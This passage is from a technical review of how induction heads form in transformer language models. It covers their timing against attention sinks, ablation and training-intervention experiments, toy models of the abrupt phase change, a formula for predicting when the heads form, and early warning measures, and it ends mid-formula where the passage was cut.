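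| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 | 264 |
| OLMoE | 20 | 41 | 419 |

From the first and last columns, Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in the two OLMo models, measured in tokens (the ratios are 11.5 and 21). But the checkpoints are far apart, and either change could have happened anywhere between them. Sinks passed the halfway mark between 117 and 264 billion tokens in OLMo, and between 104 and 419 billion in OLMoE, where the induction heads were already present at the first available checkpoint. The data show only that sinks reached the halfway mark at least five times later than induction heads formed in each model. In OLMoE, the sinks also began to spread early, reaching a tenth of the heads by 41 billion tokens.

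The Pythia results don't settle the matter, because induction heads and the first sinks both appeared between the checkpoints at about 1 and 6 billion tokens. A separate measurement in the same paper narrows the range for induction heads, since the best head already scored 125 times the baseline at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

Xu's date for induction in OLMo is surprisingly late. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo family out of their study because they expected its first checkpoint to come after the phase change. Xu's requirement of three strong heads may explain part of the difference. An earlier date for induction would widen the gap with sinks, so induction still appears to come first in OLMo, though Xu had just one training run for each model. The phase change that Olsson and colleagues described is the induction event, so a report that attention "emerges" later in training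 may be about sinks.

### A one-layer model that can do induction

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the rise in in-context learning. Barez and colleagues add that removing a head from a finished model can't show this either, because it shows what the model needs now, not what caused the ability to develop. The best test is to change whether or when the heads form and see whether the rise in the score changes too.

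One-layer models provide a simple control. They can't form the usual induction circuit, and their score never rises much. But they differ from deeper models in many other ways, so Olsson and colleagues built a one-layer model that could do induction. In their "smeared-key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

new key at j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1).

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and the model learns a separate α for each head. The head is ordinary if σ(α) is 1, but as σ(α) nears 0, the key at each position becomes almost entirely that of the previous token. In the sequence A B C A, a query for A will then match at B, so the head can copy B in a single layer.

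With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way. The second result matters because both two-layer models can form induction heads, and smeared keys only make this easier. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the rise should have come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues report that the results fit the simpler prediction that the whole rise comes early.

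The experiment is limited because smeared keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose, so they may allow useful attention patterns other than induction. Olsson and colleagues also present only one- and two-layer versions of these models. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may have further mechanisms.

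### Removing heads from small models

Ablation tests the heads more directly. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on the small models, removing one head at a time at checkpoints throughout training and measuring the change in the in-context learning score. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the phase change, when the ability was still developing, to the end of training.

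They also tested whether removing a head would undo the phase change token by token, by comparing the losses that rose or fell after each ablation with those that had changed across the window. This test extends the "Mrs Potter" example systematically, and in small attention-only models the evidence again suggested that induction heads were responsible. Olsson and colleagues have no explanation for two exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, yet removing it also resembled a reversal of the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

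Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Without MLPs, the final logits are essentially a sum of contributions from the heads, apart from a rescaling step, so removing a head removes its contribution. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads nonlinearly. It might use information from two heads but work fairly well with either one alone, so removing just one makes neither seem important. Removing a head might also disrupt an MLP by shifting its usual input, even if the head did nothing useful for in-context learning.

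In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), researchers removed the strongest induction head from small open models and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. They then removed the whole MLP from the same layer. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, the score for completing copied sequences fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. The head matters, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much of the ability depends on it. The test also used artificial copying, the task an induction head should be best at, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text.

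Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models because of the compute required. A larger model has more heads to test, and each test takes longer. They estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as the number of weights to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much compute.

### Other circuits that might form at the same time

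The main alternative explanation is that induction heads are one product of a wider change. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change might be when the model first learns to combine layers. Many other circuits that need several layers could then form together with induction heads, and some might contribute to the rise in the score. This is a greater concern for large models, which have more heads available for such circuits.

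The smeared-key model has only one attention layer, yet its score rises, so a jump of this kind doesn't require combining attention layers. Other multi-layer circuits could still add to the jump in a 40-layer model, and neither the smeared-key experiment nor the ablations covered models of that size.

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their own evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
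|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The table's bottom right entry, for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, seems generous. The evidence was the rough timing of the phase change from about 15 checkpoints, some examples of versatile heads, and the resemblance between small and large models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also treats the claim as more secure at the phase change than at the end of training.

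### Later experiments on training

Since 2024, several groups have intervened in training itself. Very simple models allow the most control. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training on artificial data, and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the phase change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the development of another minimal model with 19 numbers. Three of them grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head still emerged, slightly sooner and with very similar training dynamics, so the drop in loss required no wider change in this model. But a model this simple has little room for other circuits, so the result can't rule them out in a large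 one.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, worked with natural text and Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million weights. They estimated how much each piece of training text would strengthen an induction head, using

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ s.

The vector g is the gradient of the loss on that text with respect to the head's weights, and training moves the weights against it. The vector s points in the direction that most increases the head's induction score, and the matrix H adjusts for the curvature of the loss. The influence is positive when training on the text would increase the head's induction score.

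The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of repeated nonsense. The researchers retrained the models after removing or duplicating some of these texts, at most 10 per cent of the samples. Removing them delayed or held back the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The in-context learning score moved in the same direction. Removing or duplicating random texts had almost no effect on the heads. All the models eventually reached similar induction scores, so the changes mainly affected when the heads formed.

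This is stronger evidence than timing alone, since the researchers moved one event and the other followed. But repetitive text would reward any mechanism that uses earlier context, not only induction heads. Removing that text might weaken several such mechanisms at once, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. Wang and Murfet similarly found that they could speed up, delay or prevent the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters by giving selected tokens more or less weight in training. Their experiment shows that the data control the circuit, but not that the circuit causes in-context learning.

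The largest intervention separates copying from other uses of context. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights using a method called HAPAX. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the context, predicting the second token of the repeated pair didn't count towards the loss, though the model still received that token as input. The rule excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens, which measures how much of ordinary text an induction head could in principle help predict.

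After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the smaller amount of training signal did not explain the HAPAX model's low accuracy. In the ordinary model, prefix-matching scores rose suddenly, and 12 of the 128 heads eventually scored above 80 per cent. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. The HAPAX model also lacked the usual jump in the in-context learning score.

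The experiment removed the reward for copying, so it doesn't separate the effect of induction heads from that of other copying mechanisms. Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the score using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump either, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The phase change is therefore mainly a jump in the ability to reuse sequences from the context.

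Few-shot learning on tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples, developed at a similar point in training in both models. At the end of training, the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent accuracy across 34 such tasks, and HAPAX averaged 19.5 per cent. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the worked examples, HAPAX scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends. A model can therefore acquire this kind of few-shot learning without the phase change, even though the two normally occur in the same training run.

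## Why does the circuit form abruptly when training is gradual?

Each training step changes a model's weights only slightly, yet the induction circuit forms within a short part of training. The steepness of the softmax explains some of this abruptness, but in small models the weights behind the match score also start to change faster. The main explanation is that the parts of the circuit depend on one another. Improving one part barely lowers the loss until the others work, so at first the gradient on that part is small and training changes it slowly.

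### Three parts that multiply

Suppose that three numbers describe the circuit: *a* is the strength of the previous-token head, *b* the strength of the induction head's matching, and *c* the strength of its copying. Each is 0 if the part does nothing and 1 if it works perfectly. The circuit needs all three, so let its output be the product *abc*, and let the loss be

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, at a speed proportional to the slope. With very small steps, an idealization known as gradient flow, the speed of *a* is

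da/dt = (1 − abc) bc,

and the equations for *b* and *c* have the same form. The first factor is the remaining error. The second is the product of the other two parts, so if *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *a* grows at a hundredth of the speed it would have with perfect partners and the same error. As each part improves, it speeds up the other two. The table follows all three from a starting value of 0.1.

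| Time | Each part | Product *abc* | Growth rate of each part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.383 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.220 | 0.037 |

The product takes about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.125 and 1.4 more to reach 0.73. In the first five units every part doubles in strength, but the loss falls by 1.4 per cent. Someone who watched only the loss would see almost no change and then a sudden drop.

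If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 from the start, the plateau disappears. The equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a, so *a* grows fastest at the beginning and rises from 0.1 to 0.73 in 1.2 units of time. If all three parts instead begin at 0.01, the product takes about 98 units to reach 0.125, but only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. Starting with weaker parts therefore lengthens the plateau but not the jump. If all three begin at exactly zero, they never change, because every gradient is zero. That starting point is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its minimum.

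This is only an illustration. Each part of a real circuit involves thousands of weights, its output also passes through softmaxes, and some parts may be useful for other purposes. But the example still predicts that a network that starts with all but one of the parts working will learn the last one smoothly.

### Training with some parts already working

Singh and colleagues tested this prediction by supplying parts of the circuit ready-made. Their network had two attention layers and no MLPs. Each context contained images of two handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each followed by a label. Another image then showed one of the two characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorize them. It soon reached 50 per cent accuracy by dividing its prediction between the two labels in the context. It stayed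 there for a while, then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while holding some of the network's activity at ideal values throughout, a method they call clamping. The rest of the network learned as usual. They left only one head active in the second layer to keep the circuit simple.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
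|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
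| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential, with no plateau |

The jump still occurred whenever at least two parts had to develop together, and it largely vanished when only one did. Singh and colleagues conclude from this that three subcircuits drive the phase change: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. In the second row, supplying the previous-token attention pattern alone hardly changed the course of training, even though researchers often track that attention as a sign that the circuit is forming.

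The same method can explain a delay in the jump. With more classes of character, the jump came later because the model took longer to learn matching but not copying, while with more labels it took longer to learn copying but not matching. The loss curve shifts to the right in both cases, so it can't show which part caused the delay.

These experiments concern one head and an artificial task, and the run that isolated matching was only roughly exponential. Singh and colleagues say that the interaction "may" cause the phase change. They also found that the network learned sooner with eight heads in the second layer than with any one of them alone, even though a single head was enough to solve the task.

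### Which part forms first?

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the order mathematically for an even simpler network. The context is a list of N items, each followed by its label, and the network has to recall the label of one item. If each item is a vector of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. The paper proves that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large D is, so 19 numbers describe the whole process.

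The proof relies on symmetry. It assumes that all weights start at zero, every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and rotating the vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient must then have the same symmetry, which only very regular matrices have, such as multiples of the identity. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly, but the same structure appeared when the researchers trained the network in the ordinary way, on random samples.

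Experiments show that three of the 19 numbers are enough, but the proof doesn't cover this. The three play the roles of *a*, *b* and *c*. A second theorem assumes that only these three can change, that the input vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the question is always about the last item in the list. Under these conditions, copying (*c*) always forms first, then matching (*b*), then attention to the previous token (*a*). The time until *c* forms grows in proportion to N, and the times for *b* and *a* grow in proportion to N². The whole circuit therefore takes about four times as long to form when the length of a long list doubles.

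This network starts at zero, where the three-number example would stay forever. It can leave because an untrained attention layer attends equally to every position, so its output is an average that includes the right label. The label is diluted among about 2N other vectors, which gives *c* a weak gradient, of order 1/N. Once *c* has grown, *b* has a gradient too, but its signal is diluted twice, once in each layer, so the gradient is of order 1/N². When *b* and *c* are both in place, the gradient on *a* is strong and the last part forms quickly.

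Experiments on a similar recall task come close to the exponent of 2 that the theorem predicts. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that the time before the jump grew as the number of pairs in the context to the power of 2.25, so doubling the pairs made the wait about 4.8 times as long. The time also grew as vocabulary size to the power of 0.79. The theorem does not include vocabulary size, but this effect is consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding that more classes and more labels each delay the circuit. In real language models, Aoyama and colleagues can predict when the circuit forms from batch size and context size.

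### A cliff in the loss

In the three-number example, multiplication alone produces the jump. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) adds the softmaxes. The network in that paper sees eight labeled items, then has to label a ninth from the same class as one of them, with 32 possible labels. On classes the network had never seen in training, accuracy first rose slowly from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8, then jumped to nearly perfect. During the slow phase, the network was learning to guess one of the eight labels in the context, and its attention patterns showed no clear structure. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump.

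To explain this, Reddy reduced the network to three numbers that again correspond to *a*, *b* and *c*, though they can now exceed 1. With N items in the context, the match score of the right label is

y = b × e^a / (e^a + N),

and the attention on that label is

e^y / (e^y + 2N).

The first fraction is the first layer's attention to the previous token, and it scales the match score inside the exponential of the second layer's softmax. That softmax's output, scaled by *c*, goes into a third softmax, which produces the prediction. This nesting makes the circuit very sensitive to its parameters. With N = 8 and *b* fixed at 8, the attention on the right label rises from 13 per cent at *a* = 0 to 32 per cent at *a* = 1, 74 per cent at *a* = 2 and 99 per cent at *a* = 4.

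When all three numbers are zero, only *c* has a gradient. The gradient on *b* stays at zero until *c* has grown, and the gradient on *a* stays at zero until both *b* and *c* have grown. So *c* rises slowly at first, as the network learns to guess among the labels in the context. The loss then reaches what Reddy calls a cliff, where *b* and *a* grow rapidly and the loss falls sharply.

Reddy tested whether the slow phase matters by removing it. With only eight possible labels, all present in every context, guessing a label from the context is no better than guessing at random. The formula predicts that *c* then has no gradient at the start either, which leaves the network at a saddle point. Only two of six training runs learned to use the context properly. The other four improved slowly and settled on a worse solution.

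The slow phase may not be necessary in a language model. Many models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, and Reddy notes that this could supply much of *c* from the beginning. Larger models may also use mechanisms other than the one in this network.

### A simpler solution can get in the way

In Reddy's task, a crude strategy prepares the network for a better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found a case where a crude strategy delays the better one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol. Each sequence had its own random probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context.

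One way to predict the next symbol is to count how often each symbol has occurred so far. A better way is to count only the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In the sequence A B A B A B A, three of the seven symbols are B, so the first method gives B a probability of about 43 per cent. But B has followed A all three times, so the best estimate is 80 per cent (4 out of 5, after adding one imaginary observation for each symbol). The second method needs a kind of induction head that combines all the earlier matches.

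At first the transformers gave every symbol the same probability. They soon learned simple counting, and the loss then barely moved for a long time. It dropped quickly when they switched to the better method and the attention patterns of an induction circuit appeared. A one-layer transformer never made this switch.

Edelman and colleagues then trained transformers on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run, so simple counting doesn't help. These transformers learned the better method much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that simple counting had slowed the network's learning of the better method.

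A simplified model shows how that could happen. Its first gradient step correctly moves the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but it moves the first layer mainly towards attending to the current symbol, which suits simple counting, rather than the previous one. The gradient favours attention to the previous symbol only after the second layer has begun to match. Edelman and colleagues also prove that two steps of gradient descent can be enough to reach the full solution. The proof uses specially chosen learning rates and switches to more informative chains for the second step, so it doesn't show that ordinary training follows this path.

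The evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the full transformers. The mathematics also implies, more surprisingly, that on the way to the solution the first layer will attend too much to symbols three, five or any other odd number of places back, even though only the symbol one place back is useful. The transformers did develop this pattern shortly before the final drop in the loss.

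Although a plateau in the loss looks the same in both tasks, the crude strategy probably helps the induction circuit form in one and hinders it in the other. Guessing among the labels in the context trains an output stage that the induction head will later use. Counting symbols draws the first layer's attention towards the current position, and training has to reverse this before the induction circuit can work.

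### What the training data contribute

In all of these tasks the data have the same statistics throughout training, so the jump must come from the network. A language model's training text is more varied, so the jump might instead come when training happens to reach a run of unusually helpful documents. Chen and colleagues looked for such a run in Pythia models, using their estimates of how much each text strengthens an induction head. They scored every text in a window of 800 to 1,200 training steps in which the head formed. The top tenth of the texts accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly through the window, with no cluster at the jump.

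The even spread of helpful texts is weaker evidence than it seems. The algorithm, as Chen and colleagues describe it, scores all the texts against one set of weights, so the scores compare texts with one another. In a well-shuffled dataset, the helpful texts should be spread evenly anyway.

Two further experiments on the 14-million-weight model are more direct. In the first, Chen and colleagues took influential texts from earlier and later in the window and used them in steps 1,400 to 1,500, while the head was forming. Texts from every period strengthened the head more than random replacements did. In the second, they ignored the gradients from a random 95 per cent of the texts in the window, which left about 51 of the usual 1,024 texts per step. If the head had depended on a few special documents, this should have removed nearly all of them, but its induction score still rose appreciably.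 A small random sample of ordinary text was therefore enough to keep the head developing, though the result doesn't show that it formed on schedule.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract the repetitive patterns in the most influential texts and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this generated text to the training data of four Pythia models raised their induction scores at the end of the window by 10 to 16 per cent.

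Chen and colleagues describe training as steadily building up the mechanism until the model has processed enough tokens for the transition to occur. This fits the idea that a slow change can underlie a sudden one, as in grokking, where a network abruptly begins to generalize long after memorizing its training examples. But progress can be uneven even when the supply of helpful text is steady, and the jump doesn't require a threshold. The three-number example has a fixed target and no threshold, yet progress accelerates because the same error has a greater effect on each part once the other parts are stronger.

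Other evidence suggests that language models' response to repetitive text does change in this way. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured influence at successive checkpoints by making many small random changes to the weights around each one and recording which tokens' losses rose and fell together. In Pythia, the link between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to strengthen at about step 128, or roughly 270 million training tokens. It kept strengthening for about 30,000 steps and then declined. In a small language model they trained themselves, the influence of such tokens rose sharply while the induction circuit was forming.

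Lee and colleagues then gave repeated patterns extra weight in the loss for a limited time. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the circuit was beginning to form than it did earlier. The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that it makes little difference which part of the window a helpful text comes from, because Lee and colleagues varied when the model trained on such text. A model in which each part amplifies the training of the others would behave this way, but so might a model that becomes more responsive for some other reason. These experiments therefore support the explanation without confirming it.

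Language models seem to form the parts of the circuit in a different order from the simple mathematical models, in which attention to the previous token forms last. In the 14-million-weight Pythia model, Chen and colleagues studied the previous-token head over steps 0 to 1,199 and the induction head over steps 1,000 to 1,999. In the three larger models, the window for the previous-token head ended 100 steps before the one for the induction head. These windows don't show exactly when each head formed, but they suggest that the previous-token head is usually ready first.

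A language model may begin the phase change with its previous-token head largely built, probably because that head is useful by itself in ordinary text. Far fewer words can follow "because of" or "instead of" than can follow "of", so knowing the last two tokens helps a model even if it has no induction head. In the artificial tasks, the previous token has no such separate use. If the head is already largely built, only matching and copying would have to develop together. The change could still be sudden, since Singh and colleagues' network went through an even sharper jump when they supplied the previous-token head from the start. Their clamping method could test this explanation in a language model, but they leave natural language to future work.

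## Can the timing of the jump be predicted or detected early?

Researchers can estimate when induction heads will form before they start to train a model. Aoyama and colleagues found that the date depends mainly on two settings. One is the batch size B, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. By their formula, the heads begin to form after

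N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens, where e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of updates is

U = N / (B × C) = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

For a model that trains on contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates, with 16 sequences per batch. With 512 sequences per batch, it gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 updates. The larger batch needs about nine times as many tokens but just over a quarter as many updates.

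Both exponents in the formula for N would be 0 if only the amount of text mattered, and 1 if only the number of updates mattered. The fitted exponents lie in between, which makes sense if a larger batch makes each update more accurate but with diminishing returns.

### How accurate is the formula?

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, including 29 they trained themselves and six from the Pythia family. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the date of the jump. Model size made no detectable difference, so they left it out of the formula. However, the data are consistent with a model 100 times as large needing anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates.

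The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of .986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts equal a number of updates multiplied by B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the models. That shared factor would produce a high correlation even if the predicted updates were mediocre. Cross-validation is a better test. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models, it explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in updates among the rest.

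They also trained six of the settings with three random seeds each. The paper gives the average times as numbers such as 3.507, which make sense only as base-10 logarithms. The table converts them to training updates and compares them with the formula.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
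| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula gets the order of magnitude right every time, which is useful when the dates range from 800 to 20,000 updates. But the larger misses are too big to be explained by the random seed, which typically shifted the date by 16 per cent or less. The worst miss is at the longest context, where the formula predicts that doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 will cut the updates by 35 per cent, but the actual cut was only 11 per cent.

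A longer context puts more tokens into each update and contains more repetition, both of which help the circuit form. But it also makes the right earlier token harder to find, which is why longer lists delayed the circuit in the artificial recall tasks. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in long contexts the helpful effects level off and the harmful one outweighs them, though they haven't tested this explanation.

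The small models trained by Olsson and colleagues offer a rough test of the formula on data it wasn't fitted to. They used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. The formula predicts that their phase change would start at roughly 370 million tokens, but it started at about 1 billion. The long context may explain some of the gap, and so may the learning rate, which was still increasing when the change began. The formula has no term for the learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate in all the models they trained. It also omits vocabulary size, which they expect to matter. The constant 13.26 is therefore probably specific to a style of training.

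Using the formula to make induction heads form earlier doesn't always give a developer a better model. When Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context length at 1,024 and trained on a billion tokens, larger batches always made the heads form after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### What the training text must contain

The formula predicts when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on the training text. The earliest clear evidence of such a dependence comes from few-shot learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after eight labelled examples. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or look them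 up in the context. In some sequences, called bursty, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight examples.

Chan and colleagues then tested the networks on new characters with randomly assigned labels, so memorized labels were no help. The networks did better when their training sequences had been more bursty, and when the number of characters in training rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Networks that got better at using the context usually got worse at memorization. A single network could do both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language.

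Aoyama and colleagues point out that burstiness combines two properties of text, which they measured separately:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four repeats are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

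To vary these properties independently, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages and forced the second half of each 64-token sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 small models on different combinations. The dividing line between success and failure was approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

The fitted prefix-matching score reaches 0.5 at a reliability of about 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5, about 0.37 when it is 0.1, and about 0.89 when it is 0.01. These values fall in the middle of a steep slope, so heads can form at somewhat lower reliabilities. At a frequency of 0.1, for example, heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3.

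Reliability matters more than frequency. Training on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but training on text with the two numbers swapped did not, even though both texts contain equally many repeated pairs (the product is 0.09 in each case). No model trained at a reliability of 0.1 formed induction heads, however often tokens recurred, because a head that copied the previous successor in such text would be wrong nine times out of ten.

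Natural text gave a similar result. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, and more than 95 per cent of stretches that short contain no repeated pair. Aoyama and colleagues also fixed the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of stretches that contained a repeated pair. At 30 per cent, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began.

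That last finding seems to conflict with the experiments of Chen and colleagues, who delayed the formation of the heads by removing repetitive text. Both can be right, because a score that starts to rise on time but climbs slowly will reach any given level late. The evidence that the start doesn't shift is also weak, because it comes from seven settings.

### A change in the head's output

The formula predicts an average date from the settings, without any information about the particular model in training. Xu looked for a warning sign inside the model itself, by measuring how much each head's output varies from one text to another. Xu ran each checkpoint on 2,000 sequences of random filler that contain A B and later a second A, and recorded the head's output vector at the second A. The 2,000 vectors form a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the output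 lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ², the participation ratio is

PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 20 if they are spread evenly over 20 directions. A head that always attends to the first token has a ratio near 1, because its output is nearly the same whatever the text. A high ratio means the head's output depends on the text.

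The table follows head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia 1B (L4H4), the strongest induction head in the finished model. The last column gives the head's attention to the induction target as a multiple of evenly spread attention. Xu's threshold is 50.

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Attention to induction target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
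| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

L4H4's participation ratio had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head was still attending to the induction target less than it would have by chance. Xu estimates that this rise preceded the head's induction behavior by a factor of about 12 in training tokens, from 0.54 to 6.29 billion. But that estimate relies on checkpoints that skip from 1.07 to 6.29 billion, and the model's best head was already well above the threshold at 2.1 billion. If L4H4 developed on a similar schedule, the factor was closer to four.

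The warning may have come even closer to the start of the jump. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences and context of 2,048 tokens, the timing formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 820 million tokens. L4H4's attention to the target rose from 0.2 to 3.9 between the checkpoints on either side of that point. The data behind the formula included Pythia 1B, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that most of the apparent lead was the time the head took to strengthen.

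Xu reports the same order for all ten heads sampled from three models. All ten had become induction heads by the end of training, so the sample can't show how often the ratio rises in heads that never become induction heads, though it probably does so often. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) calls the ratio a general sign of specialization and ranks the heads of a 124-million-weight model by how high their ratios stayed over training. Of the top 30, 14 attended mainly to the current token, nine to the previous token and only five to the induction target. The induction heads first passed a ratio of 15 between steps 800 and 1,000, but some heads of the other two kinds also did so at step 800. Someone watching the ratio at step 800 would have known that several heads were specializing, but not which function each was developing.

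A high ratio isn't always a sign of change, either. Some first-layer heads in Pythia models start with a ratio of about 60, because attention spread at random over varied text gives varied output. Their ratio then falls during training.

The ratio does not always rise before the ability appears. Xu also trained a 51-million-weight model on children's stories, some of which mentioned a secret code and later asked for it. Closely spaced checkpoints showed that the ratio for four heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 at steps 800 to 1,000, while the model's accuracy at recalling the code rose from 5 to 92 per cent over the same steps. Removing those four heads from the trained model cut its accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, so a high ratio did mark the right heads.

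### How tightly training constrains the weights

The participation ratio describes one head at a time, while the local learning coefficient, the λ in the free-energy formula for phase transitions, describes the whole model. The coefficient is higher when there is less room to change the model's weights without raising the loss.

More exactly, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, currently at zero, and its loss is *w*². Keeping the loss below 0.01 requires *w* to be within 0.1 of zero, and keeping it below 0.0001 requires *w* to be within 0.01. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the allowed distance from zero by a factor of 10, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the same reduction in ε reduces the allowed distance only from about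 0.32 to 0.1, so λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a language model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ by taking many small, partly random steps away from a checkpoint while a penalty kept the weights close to it. They then measured how far the loss rose on average:

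estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint),

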